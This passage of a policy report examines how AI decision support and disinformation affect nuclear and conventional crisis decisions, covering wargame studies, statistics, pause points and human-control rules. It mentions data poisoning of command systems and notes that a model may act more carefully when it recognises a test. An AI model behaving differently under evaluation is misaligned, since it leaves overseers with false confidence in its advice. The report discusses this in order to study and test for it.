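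Forgeries can also spread faster than people can check them. An AI-generated video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper collapsing had 10 million views on X after 20 hours and still carried no correction. Intelligence agencies have better ways to check than the public does, including their own satellites, but they may have only minutes to do so.

The analyst Herbert Lin, whose essay Drollette introduces, expects AI to raise nuclear risks by amplifying disinformation, overloading analysts and leaving less time for decisions. Lin supports this with three hypothetical scenarios. The false report about a Chinese ship's nuclear cargo makes them somewhat more plausible, although nobody is known to have planted that error.

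AI also gives adversaries a new target for deception, the software that summarizes reports for officers. A human analyst who sees 1,000 nearly identical posts may suspect a coordinated campaign, but a careless AI summary could reduce them to "numerous local reports of explosions". Because a forger can now produce 1,000 posts almost as easily as one, a useful summary would show how many independent sources the reports have and whether any sensor data supports them.

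## What have crisis exercises tested, and what did they find?

Most experiments on trust in AI test one person at a screen for a few minutes. In a real crisis, leaders and their staffs decide in groups while an adversary acts, bluffs and responds. Researchers study such decisions with tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision makers and talk through a scripted crisis. The organisers advance the scenario with injects, new pieces of information such as a satellite image or a casualty report.

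In a Hoover Institution interview, the wargame designer Jacquelyn Schneider says a wargame has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Panda and Reddie distinguish training games from analytical games, which are used to answer a question. Some analytical games are played once or twice to explore a new problem, while others repeat one scenario many times so that researchers can draw firmer conclusions.

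*Proud Prophet*, a 1983 American wargame, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked its players. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, credits it with helping to turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. The game showed officials one way a limited war could grow, but a single game could not establish how likely that was. The same is true of most exercises on AI in warning and targeting.

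### A system that players distrusted but kept on

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a nuclear exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran with State Department funding. Policy specialists and AI researchers advised a national leader in a crisis among four fictional countries.

Each round gave AI a larger role. Players began by considering whether to bring AI into nuclear command and how to respond if a rival did. In later rounds, software merged their data into a single stream that fed a decision-support tool. An adversary then attacked the tool. The last round added targeting software.

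Players had more confidence in human sources than in machines, though Wehsener and colleagues did not measure the size of the gap. Some players said that officials have learned how much to discount a human source but not an algorithm. Others replied that people probably overrate intelligence from human sources too.

The players' greatest fear was data poisoning. They often asked how they could know that nobody had tampered with a system, especially when they depended on a single merged data stream. Some proposed reverting to the last dataset they trusted, without knowing whether engineers could do that. They also worried that leaders who doubted a system might reject its correct outputs and believe its wrong ones.

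Even so, players were willing to keep the systems on during the crisis, partly to collect better data on their accuracy. Some would test a system in a crisis but not use it. That distinction is hard to maintain because an adviser who has seen a 70 per cent warning cannot easily ignore it. It would be safer to record the outputs but hide them from decision makers until the crisis was over, though a single crisis would still provide very few outcomes to check them against.

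The players' trust also depended on the task. They saw little problem with "CasX", an imaginary tool for reducing casualties, but disagreed sharply about "DialY", which analysed the risk of escalation. Some thought DialY would suit conventional operations better, or would be more useful if it suggested ways to lower the risk. This may be partly because analysts can check a casualty estimate against maps and weapon data, but cannot check a forecast of a rival leader's reaction until the leader has reacted.

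The two professions also used the word "explainable" differently. AI researchers meant technical methods for examining a model, whereas policymakers often meant that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its conclusion. In a real crisis, a leader who heard an adviser call a system explainable might wrongly believe that an expert could explain its conclusion.

Wehsener and colleagues think the exercise would have gone very differently without the AI researchers, who knew which technical questions to ask. A real crisis meeting might have nobody with that knowledge, so its members could ask less probing questions than these players did.

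### One crisis played three times

The European Leadership Network, a London-based think tank, looked more closely at how groups use a machine's advice. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which groups played the same nuclear crisis three times on a prototype simulator. The players came from the network's programme for younger leaders and included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers.

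In the first round, players had only diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussion. The second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept all of these and added automated warnings about bias, which appeared before the group discussed its choice. The warnings marked points where bias could enter, such as when a group was about to interpret an unclear signal, but did not recommend a decision.

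Groups welcomed the AI's output when it matched their expectations ("It confirmed what we were already thinking", one player said) and tended to set it aside when it did not. Few groups discussed stopping to ask what the model's assumptions were, what data it lacked or how anyone would notice an error.

A group can reasonably give surprising advice less weight, but it should not ignore it. Suppose a group is 80 per cent sure that a rival is only holding an exercise, and consults an independent system that is right 80 per cent of the time. If the system agrees, the group should become 94 per cent sure. If it disagrees, the group should fall to 50 per cent. A group that accepts agreement but ignores disagreement will move to 94 per cent or stay at 80, so consulting the system can never make the group less confident, even when the group is wrong and the system's answer is right.

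The players also saw that a discussion could end too early. Groups tended to defer to whoever spoke confidently, and objecting became socially harder once they had reached a provisional consensus. Graphs and confidence intervals made the AI's output look rigorous, and a warning could change the subject. If the AI's output happened to match the most confident speaker's view, the group might therefore end the debate even though the evidence had not settled it.

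These findings usefully describe what can go wrong, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. Pogrebna and Paul do not report how many groups escalated in each round, and much of their evidence is players' views on how real leaders would behave. Every group also played the rounds in the same order. Players had already handled the crisis twice before the bias warnings appeared, so practice could explain any improvement. Organisers could avoid this by randomly assigning different groups to each version.

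### An AI defence that starts a crisis

Lamparth and colleagues compared 48 teams of human experts with language models in a conventional crisis game from Stanford's Hoover Institution, in which an AI system causes the emergency. Their appendix contains the game's full script.

The human teams advise the American president on a stand-off near Taiwan. Chinese militia boats are manoeuvring dangerously close to a US carrier group and have fired on a helicopter. The group's commander wants to switch on an AI system that links all the ships' defences. The system has passed its tests but has never been used in a crisis. According to the briefing, combat effectiveness will rise by 25 to 30 per cent if the system runs without human approval. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

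The organisers told some teams that the AI assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, and others 95 to 99 per cent. They also varied how well the crew had been trained. After the teams made their recommendations, the organisers announced that a destroyer in the AI network had fired on the militia boats and caused heavy casualties. Some teams then learned that China's leader thought the time was right to take Taiwan, while others learned that China had protested but called for calm, and that its boats had withdrawn.

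China's posture affected the human teams' choices. The AI's stated accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect. This is worrying if teams really ignored the stated accuracy, because over 300 encounters a system that is right 70 per cent of the time would misjudge 90, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time would misjudge three. But teams that kept a person in charge of firing may have thought the accuracy mattered less, and the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

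The scoring also makes the teams look more warlike than they were. In the second half, Lamparth and colleagues counted only diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalatory. The aggressive actions included gathering foreign intelligence and trying to preserve the status quo, so a team could be scored as turning aggressive without using force.

Joshua Keating, a reporter for Vox, played a version of the game in autumn 2025 and described it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). His team played vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission advising President Xi Jinping. They learned that their AI defence system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. After a tense discussion, they switched it on but required a human order before it fired.

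A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed US troops. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence indicated that President Trump was close to declaring an alliance with the island. According to Keating, every group in the session kept the human-in-the-loop setting, however dangerous the crisis became.

In the published script, the AI misfires whatever the team has recommended, because the organisers want to see how people respond afterwards. Keating's session probably worked the same way, so its outcome doesn't show that human approval fails to prevent accidents. The story is still a fair warning that a setting can be documented but not implemented in the software. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, told Keating that meaningful human control requires, at a minimum, that a system never exceed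 the authority people have given it.

The players' caution is also hard to apply to China. The people playing Chinese generals were American congressional-style staffers and policy specialists in a Washington conference room. Their choices show what people like them would do, or what they think Chinese officers would do.

### When a rival's AI is unknown

CSIS ran two exercises in early 2023 that came closer to a controlled experiment. The 29 players, all with at least ten years in national security, led Green, a fictional nuclear power that had promised to defend a small ally against a nuclear rival, Purple. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups and told only one group how capable Purple's AI was. Both groups otherwise received the same information.

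Purple escalated in every round, following a script that the players did not know about. After an initial dispute, it fired missiles at the ally's bases and killed four Green military advisers. In the last round it struck Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber airfields with conventional weapons, and threatened to use nuclear ones.

Knowing about Purple's AI made little measurable difference to how players combined diplomacy with force, which parts of Purple's military network they attacked, or how they rated the nuclear risk. The exception was in the last round, when players who knew about the AI chose limited conventional strikes. Those who did not know chose a more forceful response, still below the nuclear level, in the hope that it would persuade Purple to stop.

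Both groups also wanted more surveillance of Purple, although they recognised that Purple's warning software might misclassify the extra activity as preparation to attack. They accepted this because they needed to know what Purple was doing, and they relied on direct communication to limit the risk.

The difference in the last round could be real, but it could also plausibly be due to chance. CSIS describes at least six statistical comparisons. If the AI information had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one of six would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. The players in each group also talked to one another, so their answers were not fully independent. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations and more players from outside the United States.

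In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology held a second exercise on nuclear command. More than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society took part, according to its *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025). They discussed four possible futures, named the AI Stability Zone, AI Arms Race, Human Controlled Stability and Asymmetric Instability. These differed in how much nuclear command systems used AI, what rules governed it and how closely people supervised it. For each future, participants considered strategic warning, decision support and "adaptive targeting".

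This format is better suited to finding out which policies would hold up in several possible futures than to learning how a crew would treat a doubtful alert. The Institute for Security and Technology asked participants not to "fight the scenario", a common request that keeps discussion from stalling over whether the premise is realistic. But in a test of an ambiguous alert, players must feel free to suspect that what they have just been told is false.

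### A sample test of an ambiguous alert

A more informative test would give many teams the same alert, one that has several believable explanations, and change one thing at a time. The game in *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, has a good example of such an alert. A Russian drilling platform anchors under naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and NATO has to determine whether it is civilian infrastructure, a commercial venture or a military encroachment. The human players and their AI-powered adversary both receive incomplete information.

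The injects should also stay the same for every team. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes an earlier game in which a human security council and an AI one faced the same Taiwan crisis, but China's moves depended on what each council did. That is more realistic, but the two councils could soon face different crises, which would make their later decisions hard to compare.

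In an invented test of nuclear warning, a satellite reports one hot plume over the North Pacific during a tense week. Each team has ten minutes to report either an attack or a false alarm, and ground radars can confirm or rule out a missile after six. The plume comes from a civilian space launch. A notice in the files gives the launch's time and place, but the team has to look for it. Researchers randomly assign the teams to four groups.

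| Group | What the team sees | What the researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The sensor data and the files | How often teams report an attack without AI advice |
| Planted machine error | The same, plus an AI assessment giving a 70 per cent chance of attack | How much a wrong assessment misleads teams, compared with the control group |
| Conflicting second output | The same data and wrong assessment, plus another system's estimate of 10 per cent | Whether disagreement makes teams check, compared with the planted error alone |
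| Forged inject | The same data and wrong assessment, plus a fake video of a foreign leader announcing an attack | How much false confirmation adds, compared with the planted error alone |

Adding two conditions would fill gaps in the undergraduate thesis on false nuclear warnings. In one, participants would be told that the wrong 70 per cent assessment came from a human analyst. In the other, the attack would be real and the AI would miss it.

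A clock would start when the alert appeared, and software would record when each team opened each file, first asked for confirmation and reported. If a team had not reported after ten minutes, the researchers should record its time as "more than ten minutes". Leaving such teams out would make their group look faster than it was. The median, the time by which half the teams had reported, is a good summary because it does not depend on how long the slowest teams would have taken.

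The researchers should give the times for right and wrong decisions separately, because a faster decision is not always a better one. If the planted error cut the median time from seven minutes to four, most teams would be reporting before radar data could contradict the AI. But if teams in the control group found the launch notice after three minutes and correctly reported a false alarm, their speed would be a success.

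### Why small games cannot measure rates

Suppose the true rates of wrongly reporting an attack are 9 per cent in the control group, 31 per cent with the planted error and 14 per cent with the conflicting second output. The 9 and 31 per cent are close to the launch rates in the thesis. An approximate formula gives the number of teams needed to tell two rates apart:

teams per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

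Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference where none exists. For rates of 9 and 31 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0819 + 0.2139) / 0.0484, or 48.

| Rates to tell apart | Teams per group | Teams in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 9% and 31% | 48 | 96 |
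| 14% and 31% | 91 | 182 |
| 9% and 14% | about 635 | about 1,270 |

The number of teams needed rises quickly as the difference to be detected gets smaller, because the formula divides by the square of that difference. An exercise would need about 50 teams per group to show that the planted error does harm, about 90 to show that a conflicting output reduces the harm, and more than 600 to show whether some harm remains.

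These numbers are numbers of people only if each person decides alone, as in the thesis. A team that decides together gives only one answer. With about 4.5 players per team, as in the Hoover game, comparing 9 with 31 per cent would need around 430 players, and comparing 9 with 14 per cent about 5,700. There may not be that many qualified warning officers in any country.

The same formula helps interpret results that show "no effect". If the 48 Hoover teams were split evenly between the two levels of AI accuracy, each level had 24 teams. With groups of that size, the game had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about as large as the gap between 31 and 69 per cent. The accuracy figures may have had a smaller but still important effect on the teams, which the game could have missed.

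Unanimous results can mislead too. Keating does not say how many groups were in his session, but if there were five and all kept a human in the loop, up to 45 per cent of similar groups might still choose otherwise. At that rate, five groups in a row would all keep the human about 5 per cent of the time. Likewise, if 30 teams never recommend a launch, the true launch rate could still be almost 10 per cent. By the same standard, about 3,000 teams would all have to refrain before researchers could rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would still be alarmingly high for nuclear weapons.

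These requirements far exceed common practice. League and Dawson found that most games described as analytic lacked adequate tests of statistical significance and enough control runs, and they attribute the small numbers to real limits on resources. Larger efforts are possible. In 2018 Schneider designed a nuclear crisis game whose players have included former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an Atlantic article republished by Reader Supported News, reports that it had been played 115 times. Split between two versions, that many games would be enough to distinguish a rate of 9 per cent from one of 31 per cent, but not from one of 14 per cent.

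Researchers can learn more from each team by measuring quantities, such as decision time, as well as yes-or-no choices. If decision times typically vary by about four minutes around the average, 63 teams per group would be enough to detect a two-minute difference. Each team could also face several alerts in random order. This would require fewer players, but they learn as they go, and a crew that sees six alerts in an afternoon will treat them differently from a crew that sees one in a year.

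Rautenbach recommends experimental wargames, which simplify the rules so that researchers can isolate one factor and play dozens or hundreds more games. He notes that the institute's exercise on nuclear command was not one of these. The two methods work well in sequence. For example, researchers might learn from a discussion with 20 experts that advisers keep a distrusted system on the screen, then use a simpler game with hundreds of teams to measure how much it influences them.

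### What exercises cannot show

Even a very large exercise could not show how people act when the stakes are real, because players know that nobody will die. Some may take risks to see what happens, while others may act more cautiously than they would under attack because colleagues are watching. Nobody knows which tendency is stronger. Panda and Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that games are probably more realistic than surveys because players' decisions have consequences. But researchers have no real nuclear exchange to check the games against.

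Researchers could make partial comparisons with events short of war, such as by putting crews through the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and comparing their decisions with the official records. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship with more speculative fears about AI. That report could provide a modern conventional case if the Pentagon released the details.

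The setting of an exercise also changes how much a sensible player should trust an alert. Real warning crews know that nearly every alert is false, while players in a crisis exercise expect a crisis. With the detector used earlier to illustrate Bayes' rule, an alert means about a 1 per cent chance of attack when attacks are very rare. A player who thinks the organisers are as likely as not to have scripted an attack should be 99.9 per cent sure of one after the same alert. If most players believed the alert, organisers would therefore learn little about whether crews would believe it on an ordinary night. Organisers could reduce this problem by hiding one unusual alert among weeks of routine training shifts.

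Some of the exercises scripted the adversary's or the AI's behavior. Purple escalated regardless of what Green did, and the AI in the Hoover game misfired regardless of what the players recommended. Scripting makes teams easy to compare, but researchers cannot learn whether a cautious response would have calmed the other side.

A live AI model may behave differently in an exercise if it recognises that it is being tested, as may have happened in the anti-scheming tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research. A crisis between "Green" and "Purple" would be easy to recognise as a test. If the model gave more careful advice in the exercise than on a real shift, officers would leave with too much confidence in it. Most of the exercises above avoided this problem by scripting what the AI did, so they provide evidence about the players but not about how a real model would behave.

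Testers could check whether a model behaves differently in exercises by giving it the same recorded sensor data twice, once labelled as an exercise and once presented as a normal shift. Exercise labels exist to prevent a repeat of November 1979, when a test scenario appeared on NORAD's live displays. Because the second run would have no such label, it would need a separate copy of the system with no connection to working command posts. Matching answers would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the model might have recognised both runs as tests.

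## Where should a human be required to stop and check?

In the crisis exercises, players often insisted that a person approve any shot, but few groups discussed stopping to question the machine's output. An armed force can write such a stop into its procedures as a pause point, where nobody may proceed until a person has made a specified check.

Planners defining a pause point must decide what triggers it, what has to be checked, who checks it and what happens if time runs out. In conventional targeting, for example, the pause might be triggered when nobody has seen an image of the target taken in the last 48 hours. An analyst from outside the team that nominated the target would then have to find a newer image and compare it with the target file. If none arrived by take-off, the strike would not go ahead. A rule that "a human approves every strike" is much weaker because it doesn't specify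 what the human must check.

The American rule that two independent sources must confirm a nuclear attack already works much like a pause point.

If a human runs out of time to check an action, it stops when the human is in the loop but goes ahead when the human is only on the loop. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV in June 2026, reports that military leaders revised the American targeting doctrine in April but did not publish it. A new chapter describes a future shift towards keeping humans on the loop, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

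### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | Check | Who makes it | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only evidence is machine-generated | Open the original data and look for one source the software did not process | An analyst who did not produce the claim | No strike, boarding or launch |
| Outputs conflict | Find out what each system relied on and whether both are working | The duty officer | Treat the claim as unconfirmed |
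| Nobody can trace the source | Follow the claim back to a sensor reading or document, and note its age | An intelligence officer cleared to see the source | Mark the claim as untraced and do not act on it alone |
| Forces are about to change alert level | Confirm the warning independently and consider how the rival will read the move | The commander giving the order | Take only steps that crews can quickly reverse |
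| The target belongs to a nuclear-armed state | Confirm what it is and whether it serves nuclear forces | A senior commander or political leader | No attack, except in immediate self-defence |

A rule requiring a human to check machine-generated evidence could have stopped the plan to board the Chinese ship much earlier, because the claim about its cargo came from a chatbot. But taken literally, the rule would apply to almost everything on a warning screen, since software processes every satellite and radar reading. It would be workable if it applied only when nobody had examined the original data and no independent sensor supported the claim.

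Software can detect conflicting outputs by itself, so this trigger takes little effort to run. But conflicts may be too common to stop for every one. In Kohli's test, nine language models disagreed on two-thirds of the questions. It would be sensible to stop only for conflicts that could change the decision. Crews would still need to check unanimous outputs at random.

Of the five triggers, tracing the source probably offers the most benefit for the effort. Many claims would take seconds to trace if the record were complete, and NORAD's test scenario of November 1979 would have failed this check because no sensor reading supported it. The Minab school would have passed, because analysts knew where its database entry came from. But that entry was years out of date, so the trigger also needs an age limit. Targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that software could compare targets with public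 sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review.

A human check before each change of alert level would take little staff time, because such changes are rare, and it could break the loop in which each side treats the other's precautions as preparation for an attack. But aircraft waiting on the ground are vulnerable, so crews should be free to board and start their engines while the order to disperse waits for the check.

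A target's nationality is a good guide to the stakes in a war like the one with Iran, where few targets belong to a nuclear-armed state. In a war with Russia or China, every enemy target would require a human check, so nationality would not help planners choose which ones to check. They could limit the requirement to early-warning radars, satellites that carry both nuclear and conventional messages, and launchers that can fire both nuclear and conventional missiles.

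Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend in *AI Decision Support Systems* that operators carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. Dorsey (2025) divides that cycle into six phases in *Proportionality under Pressure* and finds that AI enters three in particular: target development, the analysis of strike options and the mission itself. In the earlier illustration, 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts had about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 daily targets. Reviewing each target in all three phases would leave less than five minutes per review.

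Suppose instead that triggers flag 50 of the 1,000 targets and reviewers spend half their time on them. Each of the 50 would get 144 minutes, and each of the others about seven and a half. This split is better only if those 50 contain a large share of the errors. Armed forces could test that on past strikes, including the ones that went wrong, but no such results are public.

### When waiting is worth the cost

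A pause costs time, and sometimes that cost is too high. If P is the chance that the threat is real, an officer should wait when:

(1 − P) × loss from acting on a false alarm > P × loss from delay

The left side is the expected loss from acting at once, and the right side is the expected loss from waiting. If the attack is real, the loss from delay is how much worse it is to respond after the pause than before it.

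For example, an alert during a severe crisis might mean a 91 per cent chance of attack. Suppose that acting on a false alarm would cause 100 units of harm and that delaying the response to a real attack would cause 5. Acting at once has an expected loss of 0.09 × 100 = 9, and waiting has an expected loss of 0.91 × 5 = 4.55. Waiting is better, even though the threat is probably real. With these losses, it remains better until the probability of attack passes 100/105, or about 95 per cent.

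The rule assumes that after the pause the officer knows whether the threat is real, but few checks are that reliable. If a check exposes only a share c of false alarms, the left side shrinks to c × 9, and waiting is the better choice only if c is above about 51 per cent. A second AI model that reads the same data as the first could easily expose a smaller share. A check might also lead an officer to dismiss a real attack, and the expected loss from that mistake should be added to the right side.

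A short missile flight time favors acting at once because delay does more harm and the check may not finish. A ten-minute check leaves 20 minutes if the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, but only five if it takes 15. If the shorter flight raises the loss from delay from 5 to 50, waiting has an expected loss of 45.5, much higher than that of acting at once. In this example, acting at once becomes the better choice when the loss from delay reaches about 10.

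Whether a short flight time justifies acting also depends on what the officer is about to do. In the table, P stays at 0.91 and the losses are invented.

| Action | Loss if the alarm is false | Loss from delay | Expected loss from acting now | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional strike with time to spare | 100 | 5 | 9 | 4.55 | Wait |
| The same strike with little time left | 100 | 50 | 9 | 45.5 | Act |
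| Firing an interceptor at an incoming missile | 1 | 100 | 0.09 | 91 | Act |
| Nuclear launch by a state whose submarines would survive | 10,000 | 50 | 900 | 45.5 | Wait |

Wasting an interceptor does far less harm than letting a missile through, so requiring a human check before each interception would usually do harm. A nuclear launch on a false alarm would start the war that the warning system exists to prevent. A state that can retaliate later should therefore wait, even when the missile's flight time is short. A state with a few vulnerable missiles might judge its loss from delay to be far higher, but in this example that loss would have to exceed about 990 before launching at once became the better choice.

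Officers cannot rely on the P shown on the screen, because the system that raised the alert may also have calculated it. They can instead use the rule in reverse, by working out how sure they would need to be before acting and then asking whether the evidence could make them that sure.

In conventional targeting, commanders often set the deadline themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force cannot excuse a failure to take feasible precautions by citing time pressure it chose. A commander who wants 1,000 strikes in a day should not count missing that quota as a loss from delay. Delay does cause a loss when it lets a target escape, such as a missile launcher about to drive away, but a naval compound can still be struck the next day.

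### Promises of human control over nuclear weapons

Most governments that have promised human control of nuclear weapons have promised it for the final decision. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, made it American policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a useful political signal from two rivals, but it did not define control or provide a way to verify it.

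A president who ordered a launch because of a false AI assessment would satisfy both commitments. In its own 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration had gone further, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decision. Guidance issued with Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove that human.

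On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though it calls for a classified annex. The 2025 law is still in force, and nothing public suggests that American practice has changed. But the explicit ban on removing people from the steps that inform a president appears to be gone.

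Congress may add a firmer rule about the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for 2027 would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Congress had not passed the act by mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain after the midterm elections.

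Several governments repeated the principle at the UN in 2026. India's delegate told a disarmament debate in October that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). ETV Bharat (2026, in Telugu) reported a broader appeal by 75 states at the first review conference of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. They urged nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons entirely under human control and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed countries, including India, boycotted the conference, so the appeal binds none of them. Members of the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, who include the United States, Russia and China, had ended their own review in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition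 Resolution* (2026).

### The gap in the rules for conventional targeting

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, is the main American policy on autonomy in conventional weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the U.S. Department of War's summary, this requirement covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks a commander's options.

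As a result, the same image-recognition model can fall under different rules. The directive applies if the model guides a drone that picks out a lorry and attacks it, but does not cover the model's output if it puts the lorry on a list and a pilot bombs it an hour later. The laws of war still apply to the pilot's strike, but the directive does not require anyone to show that the person approving the strike could examine the model's recommendation.

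The standard is also vague where it does apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. American diplomats explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. This is a reasonable argument for flexibility, since a ship under missile attack needs a different procedure from a planning cell, but it doesn't rule out specifying a check for each situation. The article adds that it is unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

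In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum did not require the update to cover decision support, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

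The Senate draft is more specific and largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that calls for "continuous and rigorous human oversight" while urging the Pentagon to maximise its use of AI. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its target selection. The Pentagon would also keep a register of failures and near misses. Some of these requirements might apply to decision support, because the bill covers AI capabilities as well as weapons. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon.

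International talks have a similar gap. Dorsey notes that the main UN forum on the subject, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons since discussions began there in 2013. In November 2026 its members agreed to develop regulations for these weapons by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Under the same headline, CNA (2026) reported that opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia had weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

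Decision support also came up in separate informal UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. There, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states had set rules on human control, reliable data and traceability. A moratorium would go much further than pause points because it would keep all such recommendations, good and bad, from reaching commanders. States that see AI as a military advantage are unlikely to accept it. The wording would apparently still allow software to check targets chosen by people for errors.

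### Fail-safe reviews

Nuclear fail-safe reviews cover the whole system before any crisis starts, whereas a pause point deals with one alert or one target. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In September 2026 she called for a new generation of these reviews, designed with AI in mind, in every country with nuclear weapons.

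Williams argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough, because AI can shape a nuclear decision from outside the command system, through intelligence analysis, cyber operations and conventional targeting. AI may also undermine two assumptions that earlier reviewers could make, that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She adds that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

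Reviewers could investigate questions that a duty officer has no time for, such as whether exercise data can still reach a live display and whether two supposedly independent sources pass through the same model. They could also rehearse each pause point to see whether the check fits into the time allowed.

Governments would keep most of the findings of such reviews secret, so one country's review might do little to reassure another. A review every few years would also fall behind if vendors' newest models reached the forces within 30 days of release, so a change of model would have to trigger at least a partial review. Independent reviews also need staff. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational test office to check AI systems under realistic conditions, but Liang reports that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

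### Whether the check is real

The main criticism of all these rules is that the person may approve whatever the machine produces. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, because people tend to over-rely on automation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that the software has already framed the choice by the time the person sees it. An officer who picks from a ranked list of ten targets may never learn what the software left out. Dorsey warns that people have treated errors in decision support as harmless because they assumed human oversight would correct them.

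Human intervention can also make things worse. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 fighter pilots, who watch closely but keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. A required human check is therefore most useful where a person has information the software lacks, such as a newer photograph or knowledge of a rival's exercise schedule.

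Defenders of human control reply that a check can be real if the person has authority, time and independent evidence. Suppose software nominates 100 targets, of which ten are wrong, and a reviewer who sees only the software's own display approves 95 per cent of both the correct and the wrong ones. One in ten of the approved targets is still wrong. With independent evidence, such as a recent photograph, the same reviewer might still approve 95 per cent of the correct targets but only 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Two of the roughly 88 approved targets would then be wrong, or 2.3 per cent.

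The procedure has to reserve time for review, because a busy headquarters will otherwise use that time to process more targets. Human Rights Watch holds that legal judgement about a strike requires training, information, time and procedures, and that the scale and speed of a system should not exceed what its users can mentally handle. A commander could meet that condition by basing the daily number of targets on the number of reviewers.

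A reviewer has authority if they can stop the action without first persuading the person who wants it, and without damaging their own career if the target turns out to be genuine. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person in the chain of command for every engagement involving AI-generated targets. This would discourage people from blaming the software. But an accountable officer with seven minutes and no second source could prevent few errors and would mostly be someone to blame afterwards.

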